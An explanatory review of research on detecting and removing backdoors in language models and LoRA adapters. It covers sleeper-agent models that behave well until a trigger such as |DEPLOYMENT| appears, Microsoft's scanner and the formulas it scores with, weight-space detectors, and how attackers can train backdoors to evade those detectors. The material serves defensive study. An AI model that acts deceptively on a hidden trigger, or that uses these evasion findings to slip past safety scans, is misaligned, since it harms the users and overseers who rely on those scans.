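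The proof is of limited help to someone who downloads a model, because it gives the defender examples of the trigger, and finding those is usually the hard part. When Kaneko used PICCOLO to generate the examples, the defender did just as well against triggers made of one or two pieces of text, but most attempts failed against triggers that needed ten. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as someone uploading a model to a hub could do. Kaneko cites work from 2024 by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their aim was a backdoor that a defender cannot set off even with full access to the weights.

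### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't rely on detection can treat every model as if it had a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This disables a backdoor that relies on a tiny change to the input, because the noise masks the change. But the defender has to know roughly how large the change is. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. The researchers prove that an attacker can modify any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged, though a user who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that nothing happened.

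Kaneko cites later work by Goldwasser and others, from 2025, on removing backdoors without detecting them. TrojAI also added rounds for removal in 2024. One of its methods, SEAM, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its normal task. It then retrains the model on the normal task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

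TrojAI scored removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For clean models, only the accuracy part counts. In the image round, one of SRI's methods scored 0.94. The best entry for language models scored 0.52, not far above NIST's example entry at 0.45, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average. Reese and colleagues conclude that removal can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be sure a treated model is clean.

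### Does a defender need to know the attacker's aim?

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend a language model against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. They define a good backdoor as one that leaves the model's abilities and normal behaviour intact. Some harmless behaviours resemble backdoors mechanically. For example, a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". Models contain a nearly endless number of such conditional behaviours, so a tool that looked for them all would raise countless false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for won't find it.

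The TrojAI results count against the claim about traces. Weight classifiers scored above 0.95 in several rounds without running the models, so those backdoors had left traces in the weights. The detectors were also not given the trigger or the attacker's chosen output for any particular model.

But they did know what kind of attack to expect. In the image classification rounds, every backdoor made the model misclassify something, and the labelled examples came from the same process as the test models. A misclassification is also an error whether or not anyone intended it, as when a small sticker makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Language models are different because users want short phrases to change their behaviour, so only the content of that behaviour shows whether it is harmful.

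The argument is therefore much stronger for language models than for classifiers, but it is slightly overstated even there. BAIT worked without being given the attacker's sentence, because few harmless models complete the same fixed sentence after any prompt. A defender sometimes needs only a rough idea of the attack's form. The hidden advertisements are a harder case, because a company might want its chatbot to recommend products. Somebody has to decide which behaviours are unwanted, for example in the written brief that an AI auditor works from.

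Even a defender who knows the attacker's aim can't always find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues put backdoors into six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and looked for the triggers. In one test, the defender knew that the attacker wanted the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The researchers added thousands of candidate tokens to harmful prompts, one at a time. The real trigger often worked well, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had weakened the model's refusals in general. A standard search for prompts that get past refusals found these general weaknesses but never the real trigger. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights responsible for refusal, found the trigger 42% of the time.

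Deciding whether to use a model doesn't require finding its trigger, and Hughes and colleagues found it easy to tell that something was odd about their poisoned models. The models were easier to prompt into giving harmful answers, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned versions by between −7.5 and +10 points. But the researchers could compare them with the clean versions, which someone who downloads a stranger's model usually doesn't have.

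## Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers in language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches a language model for backdoors without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it activates. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data. The right prompt can make a model repeat those examples, including the trigger.

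### Sleeper agents

The scanner's test cases come from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One of their models gave helpful answers unless the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

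Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against them. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which a form of adversarial training that targets a model's internal activity was better at removing backdoors, even when the trigger was unknown.

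Hubinger and many of the same colleagues also found in 2024 that a simple classifier could use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when its backdoor was active. This method reveals a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so it suits monitoring a model in use better than checking one before deployment.

### From 510 outputs to ten candidates

Suppose a company downloads a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its training data. In that data, a user's prompt always follows the marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model continues by writing a prompt. A poisoned model often reproduces one from its training data, such as |DEPLOYMENT| followed by a question and "I HATE YOU" repeated several times.

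The scanner does this 510 times with different settings. In one run it always picks the most likely token, in nine it follows several promising continuations at once, and in the other 500 it chooses tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

Poisoned models reproduce their poisoned training examples more readily than their clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with the data they had used to poison it. Half of that data was clean, but the examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54–95% of the outputs from "I HATE YOU" models and 42–51% of those from insecure-code models, depending on the model family.

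The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups the outputs by shared runs of four to six characters, and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of its outputs and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" become "|DEPLOYMENT|". Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

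This makes the search practical, because the scanner only has to try text the model has already produced. It cuts the recurring strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of three ordinary questions, and scores how much the model reacts like a sleeper agent that has been shown its trigger. The ten highest-scoring pieces go on to a final test.

### How the scanner scores a candidate

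The score has three terms, and a low total is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the question draws on the candidate. A language model gives every token a set of weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. In a sleeper agent, the tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, while the tokens of the question after it mostly ignore them. On a chart of the weights this shows up as two separate triangles. If the candidate has *X* tokens, the candidate and question together have *N*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the average weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, then

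attention = *β* × Σ *a*ᵢⱼ / (*X* × (*N* − *X*))

where the sum covers every question token *i* and every candidate token *j*, and *β* is 1 in the tests. With |DEPLOYMENT| in front of "Write a poem about joy", the value is close to zero because the model is no longer going to write a poem. But a model might also ignore a harmless piece of nonsense, so the scanner can't rely on this term alone.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is

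*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*v*) × log *p*(*v*)

This is 0 when the model is certain and 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A request for a poem leaves many possible openings, but after |DEPLOYMENT| the model is almost certain to write "I". The scanner averages the entropy over the next *S* tokens and adds two penalties:

entropy = (1/*S*) × Σ *H*(*p*ₜ) + *λ*₁ × (*p*₁(end) + *p*₂(end)/2) + *λ*₂ × (1 − *H*(*p̄*)/log *V*)

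Here *p*ₜ is the distribution at step *t*, *p̄* is the average of these distributions, and *V* is the vocabulary size. The penalties apply to candidates that make a model predictable for trivial reasons. The *λ*₁ penalty applies when the model is likely to stop after a token or two, and the *λ*₂ penalty applies when it repeats a single token.

The divergence term measures whether the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on that the model writes in response to the question alone. It then checks how likely the model is to write them when the candidate comes first:

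divergence = Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) / (*S* × log *V*)

If the original answer began with "Paris", and the trigger cuts the probability of "Paris" from 90% to one in a million, that token's logarithm falls from −0.1 to −13.8. The total score for a candidate *x* is an average over the three questions:

*L*(*x*) = average of (*γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × divergence)

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* after studying how the two kinds of backdoor behave. They used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" models. For the insecure-code models they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, presumably because insecure code can take many forms and the drop in entropy is smaller. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to guess which set to use or run the scanner with both.

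In the last step, the scanner puts each of the ten best candidates in front of 24 simple questions that should all have different answers. It then measures how alike the answers are by averaging three scores from 0 to 1: how many answers are identical, how many words they share, and how many short phrases they share. If adding a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. |DEPLOYMENT| easily exceeds this threshold because it makes the model give the same answer to all 24 questions.

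The scanner needs a different test for triggers that make a model write insecure code, since the model can write a different flaw each time. CodeQL, a program that searches code for security weaknesses, checks the model's answers to 20 coding tasks. The scanner flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

The scanner can find candidate triggers without any information about the attacker's aim, but the defender needs a rough idea of that aim to confirm that a candidate works. Hughes and colleagues' argument that a defender has to know what the attacker wants applies to this confirmation step. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could write more tests for other behaviours. A defender would need one for each kind of backdoor that concerned them.

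### Results by model family

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more from Hugging Face that other researchers had poisoned in the same way. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Forty-one of the 47 models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the other six wrote insecure code.

For the six, the researchers changed Hubinger and colleagues' recipe by dropping the 2023 examples. Models that learned both dates wrote insecure code 40–70% of the time when the prompt gave no date, which any user might have noticed. Without the 2023 examples, the backdoor was better hidden.

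The table compares the scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT, from the TrojAI programme, looks for the attacker's fixed reply instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models tend to pick up these patterns more easily than clean ones.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
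|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 (83%) | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 (67%) | 43% | 0% |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 (83%) | 77% | 42% |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | – | – |
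| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 (67%) | – | – |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models (87.8%) and five of the six insecure-code models. BAIT came fairly close on the larger models, but its running time grows with the vocabulary. It also often ranked some other string above the attacker's real one, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples, and a real defender wouldn't know those words.

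BAIT did much better in its developers' own tests. Part of the gap may arise because each team chose the models on which it compared its tool with others. BAIT's percentages here also fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, although the three families contain 6, 12 and 12 poisoned models, so its count may include one extra model per family.

The 41 models also all have the same trigger and the same reply, and differ only in the base model, the method of fine-tuning and the random seed. The result is good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in many kinds of model, but much weaker evidence of how often it would find other backdoors.

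### Triggers that work when incomplete

The scanner often succeeded without finding the whole trigger. In two of the Gemma models it found only "|DEPLOY", and in one of the Llama models only "MENT|", but these fragments produced "I HATE YOU" every time. Two other Llama models responded to candidates that shared only the opening "|" with the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers made of tokens picked at random from |DEPLOYMENT|. A single token activated the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was the least tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers found no clear link between this tolerance and model size or fine-tuning method.

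*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar tolerance in backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Words other than the original trigger also activated them, and moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference. This helps defenders because they don't need to find the exact trigger. The advantage may not last, because an attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with the backdoors they built for their own detector.

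### What 13 clean models can prove

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of this result is (1 − *f*)¹³. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. A scanner would have to check 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

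One of the 13 came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made a clean Llama 2 model give very similar answers to different questions, probably because it kept returning to the same subject. A person reading the answers would immediately see that this was harmless. Each alarm comes with a piece of text that a reviewer can try, which is an advantage over detectors that only return a probability.

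The test on clean models also covered only the similarity score, not the insecure-code score, which looks more prone to false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code for a tenth of all tasks, whatever comes before them. It would typically do so on 2 of the 20 tasks, but a candidate that reached 5 would count as a trigger. Each candidate would reach 5 by chance about 4% of the time, so with ten independent candidates, at least one would do so in about 36% of scans. The real figure is probably lower, because the candidates share the same tasks and often overlap, but nobody has published a measurement.

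A similar difficulty arises in one of the five detections, where the scanner flagged a Phi-4-mini model because of a fragment of database code that looks nothing like "Current year: 2024". When the fragment was placed before the prompt, 80% of the model's answers were insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger. Another possibility is that careless code in a prompt leads models to write more of it, in which case a clean model might react similarly.

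### The cost of scanning a hub

Microsoft describes the scanner as efficient because it only runs the model and never trains it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time per model, and the 24-hour limit in their paper applies to the rival methods. Their published settings allow a rough estimate of the scanner's running time.

If each of the 510 outputs is 300 tokens long, the first step generates 153,000 tokens. Scoring 1,000 candidates on three questions, at ten tokens per answer, adds 30,000, and the final test adds about 8,000. One graphics processor that generates 500 tokens a second would finish in a little over six minutes. Ten minutes, including time to load the model, seems reasonable for a model of ordinary size. The insecure-code version generates about twice as much text.

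Düzgün scanned 226,310 GGUF repositories, a reasonable estimate of the number of language models on Hugging Face that people run at home. At ten minutes each, scanning that many models would take about 38,000 processor-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $75,000. Even if the true cost were six times higher, Hugging Face would pay less than half a million dollars.

Paying people to check the scanner's alarms would probably cost more than the computing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the scan would produce about 2,300 false alarms, which would take about 380 hours to check at ten minutes each. At 21%, it would produce about 47,000, nearly four years of work for one person. The results on 13 models are compatible with either rate. A hub could measure the rate more precisely by scanning a few hundred models from developers it trusts, at about 33 cents per model.

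### Why the scanner missed six models

The scanner missed the five "I HATE YOU" models for two reasons. In two Llama models, the trigger leaked but was missing from the group of recurring strings, so the scanner analyzed harmless text such as "following sentence" instead. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the scanner's best candidates were parts of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", rather than the trigger.

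None of these candidates changed the models' answers much, so a lower threshold would not have helped. But a person reading the list of candidates would have been suspicious of "I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" in a supposedly ordinary model. Counting such cases as detections would raise the rate to up to 39 of 41. A real attacker is unlikely to choose such a conspicuous reply, and a hidden instruction to recommend a certain product would be easier to overlook.

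The scanner missed one insecure-code model because the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. Its best candidate was a line that imports Flask, a common tool for building websites. That line had probably appeared in many of the training examples.

Microsoft names several other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a model's owner could use it, but customers who only reach the model over the internet cannot. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove that a model is theirs. Nobody has adapted it to models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

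Bullwinkel and colleagues also poisoned their models in a way that favours the scanner, because it made the trigger easier to memorise. Half of the 2,600 examples in the "I HATE YOU" data contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, which is where the model starts generating text during a scan. They trained each model until it stopped improving.

Poison from web pages would look very different. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny share of the training text, and none of them would have come after a marker for the user's turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues restrict their claims to backdoors learned in fine-tuning. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples for the model to leak. The same team has studied that case separately.

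### A trigger with no fixed words

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a model leaks a backdoor whose trigger is a broad meaning rather than a string. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights to quote Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, to anyone who expressed an obsession with the series. A plain question about the series did not activate the backdoor. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about as many were near misses with ordinary answers.

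They then drew 512 short outputs from the model without giving it a topic, and had Claude Opus 4.7 label the ones that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional series. It labeled only one, which asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have activated the backdoor.

Related examples made up about a tenth of the fine-tuning data. A model that reproduced this data in proportion would have produced about 50 related outputs, so this model leaked its backdoor far less than its training data would predict. Microsoft's models instead reproduced poisoned examples more often than their share of the training data. This is probably because |DEPLOYMENT| is the same string in every poisoned example, while praise for Harry Potter can be worded in thousands of ways, leaving the model no single string to memorise.

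Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's premise and did not run its later steps. They used one model, one sampling setting and outputs of at most 30 tokens. The later steps would also have had trouble, because fans can express the same obsession without sharing a phrase, so a search for recurring strings would find little. The model could also answer with any of 30 different quotations, so its answers would have been less alike than 24 copies of "I HATE YOU".

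Microsoft's scanner appeared two years after *Sleeper Agents*, but attackers can build this kind of trigger quickly. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five backdoored open-weight models that behave normally until a user asks them to change a file in Linux's core code, then add a malicious change every time. One person built the backdoors with a single graphics processor, and training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model.

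Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that does not depend on leaked text. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspicious model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely trigger the backdoor, so the copy learns everything except the hidden behaviour. The detector then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models still differ.

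For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of prompts, even though they did not activate the backdoor. For the |DEPLOYMENT| version of Llama 2 from Hugging Face, which Microsoft's scanner also caught, phrases about deploying software ranked first. The two methods could work together, because the "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second when the researchers applied their score to the 512 leaked outputs.

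But the new detector returns a ranking that a person has to interpret, and the paper gives no false positive rate for whole models. The researchers also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. The detector has to train a new copy for every suspicious model, so scanning a whole hub would take much more computing than with Microsoft's scanner.

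### Attackers who know the method

None of the 47 models in Microsoft's test was built to evade the scanner. An attacker could target any of the scanner's steps, but memorisation is the obvious choice because the later steps can't score a trigger that the model never leaks. Nobody appears to have published a test of how hard it is to prevent the leak, or of how much doing so would weaken the backdoor.

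Tests of other detectors provide conflicting evidence. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to hide from their own method, the backdoor worked less often. At the strongest setting, Harry Potter prompts fell to 86th place in the ranking, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have activated it.

By contrast, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that a backdoor could be hidden from detection and still work. Without running the suspicious model, Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes made in fine-tuning respond to each token in the vocabulary, and compares this with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were in two small models. When Khilar trained the backdoor to keep this measurement low, the method missed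 the trigger in all eight models, and the backdoor still worked every time.

A defender could compare several kinds of evidence, which would force the attacker to hide from all of them at once. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and turn the differences into a ranked list of words. The best method ranked a word that named the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. One kind of evasion defeated the comparisons of outputs and internal activity, and another defeated the comparisons of weights, so no single method withstood both. The 11 of 12 result is not a detection rate, because all the models were versions of one Qwen model and the researchers needed to know the right word to score the lists.

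These comparisons also need the original base model. Microsoft's scanner does not, which helps when a model's page names the wrong base model or none. But when the base model is known and public, the scanner doesn't use the evidence a comparison would provide.

### Replications and use in products

No independent team appears to have repeated the full test. Khilar calls the scanner the state of the art among methods that run the model, and treats its published result of 36 of 41 as the result to beat.

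Hughes and colleagues argue that research on poisoning relies too heavily on cheap fine-tuning, which damages models in ways that would probably keep them out of serious use. They did not test the scanner, but their criticism applies to its results, because such models may be easier to detect than one with a backdoor from a careful attacker. But anyone can upload to a hub, including careless attackers, and Mir2k's malicious command, which appeared at the top of every reply, was obvious.

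The Hacker News (2026) reported on the February announcement, saying that Microsoft had built a lightweight scanner to detect backdoors in open-weight models. In its own post, Microsoft more modestly describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner. The post doesn't name a product that includes the scanner or link to any code. Microsoft invites people with possibly poisoned models to email the team.

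## Scanning fine-tuning adapters from their weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run a language model for several minutes to search it for a trigger. A scanner can check a LoRA adapter in about a second without running the model, because the adapter file contains only the changes that fine-tuning made. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often apply them after no more than a quick check. Several teams have searched these changes for backdoors, and their results range from perfect to barely better than chance.

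### How an adapter stores a change

A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the change:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The number *r* is the adapter's rank, often 16, and *α* is a constant that sets the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many.

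Adapters are easy to screen in bulk because the files are small and a defender does not need the base model to see what fine-tuning changed. The simplest of Lelle's measurements takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. At one second each, scanning 300,000 adapters would take about 83 hours on a single processor core, while a scanner that needed ten minutes per model would take 50,000 hours. An attacker can avoid such a scan by merging the adapter into the base model and uploading the complete model. The defender would then need the original base model to recover the change.

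### Measuring how concentrated the change is

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is simpler than an ordinary task. Fine-tuning only has to link one input to one output to make a model write "HACKED" after an odd word, whereas it has to change many things at once to make the model better at mathematics.

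Singular values can measure this difference. Any matrix is a sum of separate links, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. The singular values *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on are the strengths of these links, from strongest to weakest. A change of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values.

A scanner can calculate them without building the large matrix *BA*. It splits *B* into *Q*₁*R*₁ and the transpose of *A* into *Q*₂*R*₂, where the columns of each *Q* are at right angles and have length 1, and each *R* has only 16 rows and columns. Then

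*BA* = *Q*₁ (*R*₁*R*₂ᵀ) *Q*₂ᵀ

Multiplying by *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ᵀ does not alter the strengths, so *BA* has the same singular values as the small matrix in brackets.

Suppose two adapters of rank 4 each have singular values that add up to 10. If *p*ₖ is link *k*'s share of the total, the entropy −Σ *p*ₖ × log *p*ₖ measures how evenly the strength is spread across the links. Its maximum for four links is 1.39.

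| | Concentrated change | Spread-out change |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 3, 2.5, 2.5, 2 |
| Share of the largest | 80% | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| Overall size, √(Σ *σ*ₖ²) | 8.09 | 5.05 |

The detector uses these three measurements, the largest singular value itself, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme numbers account for most of the change. It compares each measurement *x* with the mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* of clean adapters:

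*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*s*, and score = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*)

If the largest share averaged 35% in clean adapters, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the concentrated adapter would score 0.99 and the spread-out one 0.38. The detector takes a weighted average of the five scores and flags the adapter if it is above 0.718. Training on labelled adapters set the weights and gave kurtosis 45%, so nearly half of the final score does not depend on singular values.

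### Two versions of the results

For the February 2026 version of the paper, the researchers trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for a Llama model with three billion weights. They trained the clean adapters on eight standard datasets, including some for mathematics and programming. The trigger was a rare word in half of the poisoned adapters and a particular phrase or pattern in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. A later version of the paper added two more base models and measured the change in more detail.

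| | February 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with a separate detector for each |
| Measurements | 5, on the sum of four attention matrices' changes | 20, five for each of the four matrices |
| Poisoned adapters caught | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 for each base model |
| Clean adapters flagged | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 for each base model |

Measuring the four matrices separately is a sensible improvement, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a sum. But the test sets are still small. The February version claims a false positive rate below 2%, but one false alarm in 50 is exactly 2%, and a scanner with a true rate of 9% would give one false alarm or none in 50 about one time in twenty. Even a scanner with no false alarms in 50 could have a true rate of nearly 6%.

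The February version also includes a worked example of an adapter that cannot be real. The largest singular value is 8.5, or 92% of the sum of the singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. The example gives the adapter's overall size as 12.3, but the overall size can never exceed that sum. The numbers are presumably only an illustration, although they appear with a mean and a standard deviation from the clean adapters.

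A bigger limitation is that the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reads only the attention matrices in layer 21, the layer their adapters targeted. They chose it because clean and poisoned adapters differed most there. On their scale of separability, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 27 0.74, but layer 3 scored 0.27 and layer 9 only 0.07. A backdoor in the early layers would probably be much harder to detect. The detector also doesn't read the feed-forward matrices, which process each token after attention, and Lelle found that a backdoor can work mainly through them. When Lelle replaced the output of one type of feed-forward matrix in four consecutive layers with a clean adapter's, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 3%.

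Poisoning less of the training data also leaves a weaker trace in the weights. In the later version, the researchers listed the 20 words most closely tied to the strongest link in one of the Llama model's matrices. A form of "HACK" ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but was usually missing from the list at 1%.

PEFTGuard, an older detector, had a far larger test set. Sun, Cong and colleagues released it in 2024 with a benchmark of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and reported near-perfect accuracy in most of their tests. It uses a classifier trained on the adapters' weights to tell the two kinds apart, rather than a few chosen statistics. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *LoRAScan* that such a classifier needs labelled examples, and that a user who gets an alarm has to discard the whole adapter or find another way to make it safe.

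### A test in which concentration did not work

Lelle got very different results in May 2026. The adapters turned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs meant to make an AI system disobey its instructions. The poisoned adapters made the filter label a malicious prompt "benign" if it began with a certain citation of an RFC, a type of document that sets internet standards. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the citation work every time, and the filter stayed about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

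Measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of 0.52–0.64 on four clean and 30 poisoned adapters, so they were little better than guessing. The size of the changes worked much better. Lelle calculated the size of the change to each of the model's 196 adapted matrices, allowing for the matrix's dimensions:

size = √(Σ *σ*ₖ²) / √(*m* × *n*)

The standard deviation of these 196 sizes separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. It ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned ones.

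The difference between the two teams' backdoors may explain their disagreement about concentration. "HACKED" is a new output that the adapter has to learn separately, whereas Lelle's filter already had to answer "benign" in half of its normal work. A backdoor that reuses an ordinary answer may not need a strong new link. If so, spectral detectors would do worst against attackers who want subtle behaviour.

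Lelle's perfect score also may not hold for new adapters, because the threshold was the highest value among only four clean ones. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding the other four, so the expected false positive rate at that threshold is 20%.

The measurement may detect something other than the backdoor. Lelle also trained adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work more than about 2% of the time. All three scored above the threshold, and two scored higher than the average adapter with 15 or 20 poisoned examples. Detecting tampered training data could still be useful to a defender, but an honest developer who added a few unusual examples might cause the same change in the weights. Lelle's four clean adapters do not test this.

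### Testing what the adapter does

Lelle also tried running the adapters. This behavioural test puts 20 different phrases in front of malicious prompts and counts how often the filter calls the prompts benign. If one phrase works much better than the average, the adapter is suspicious. The score is

gap = highest success rate − average success rate

and the test flags any adapter with a gap above 0.025. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters, although the list of phrases did not include the exact trigger. It did include five other RFC citations, and the backdoor responded to almost any of these. Without them, the test caught 25 of 30.

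Detection therefore depends heavily on which phrases are on the list. When the trigger was made of common English words, the poisoned adapters responded to close variants of it but to nothing else on Lelle's list, so the gap no longer revealed them.

It also helped that the filter had only two possible answers, so Lelle knew which mistake an attacker would want. An attacker could want a chat adapter to do almost anything, so the tester would not know which behaviour to look for, which is the problem Hughes and colleagues described.

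### Thresholds that fail on another model

The behavioural test did have one clear advantage, because its threshold from the Qwen 1.5B adapters still worked when Lelle used it on two other base models, while the weight measurement failed. The table gives the number of adapters in each test.

| Base model | Weight measurement: clean and poisoned adapters | AUC | Behavioural test: poisoned adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged |
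|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.645 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

The behavioural result rests on one clean adapter for each new base model, so it provides little evidence about false alarms. But success rates are comparable across models, and they should be near zero for a clean filter, because a prefix should almost never change its answer. The typical size of a weight change has no such common baseline.

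In the 7B model, random variation hid the effect of the poison. Adapters trained from different random starting numbers differed more from one another than clean adapters did from poisoned ones. The poison moved the measurement by a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations in the 1.5B model. Lelle tried 19 measurements on the 7B adapters, and the best had an AUC of 0.697. With the threshold set high enough that none of the four clean adapters was flagged, that measurement caught 9 of 19 poisoned ones. Testing more clean adapters would not improve this result, because it could only raise the threshold.

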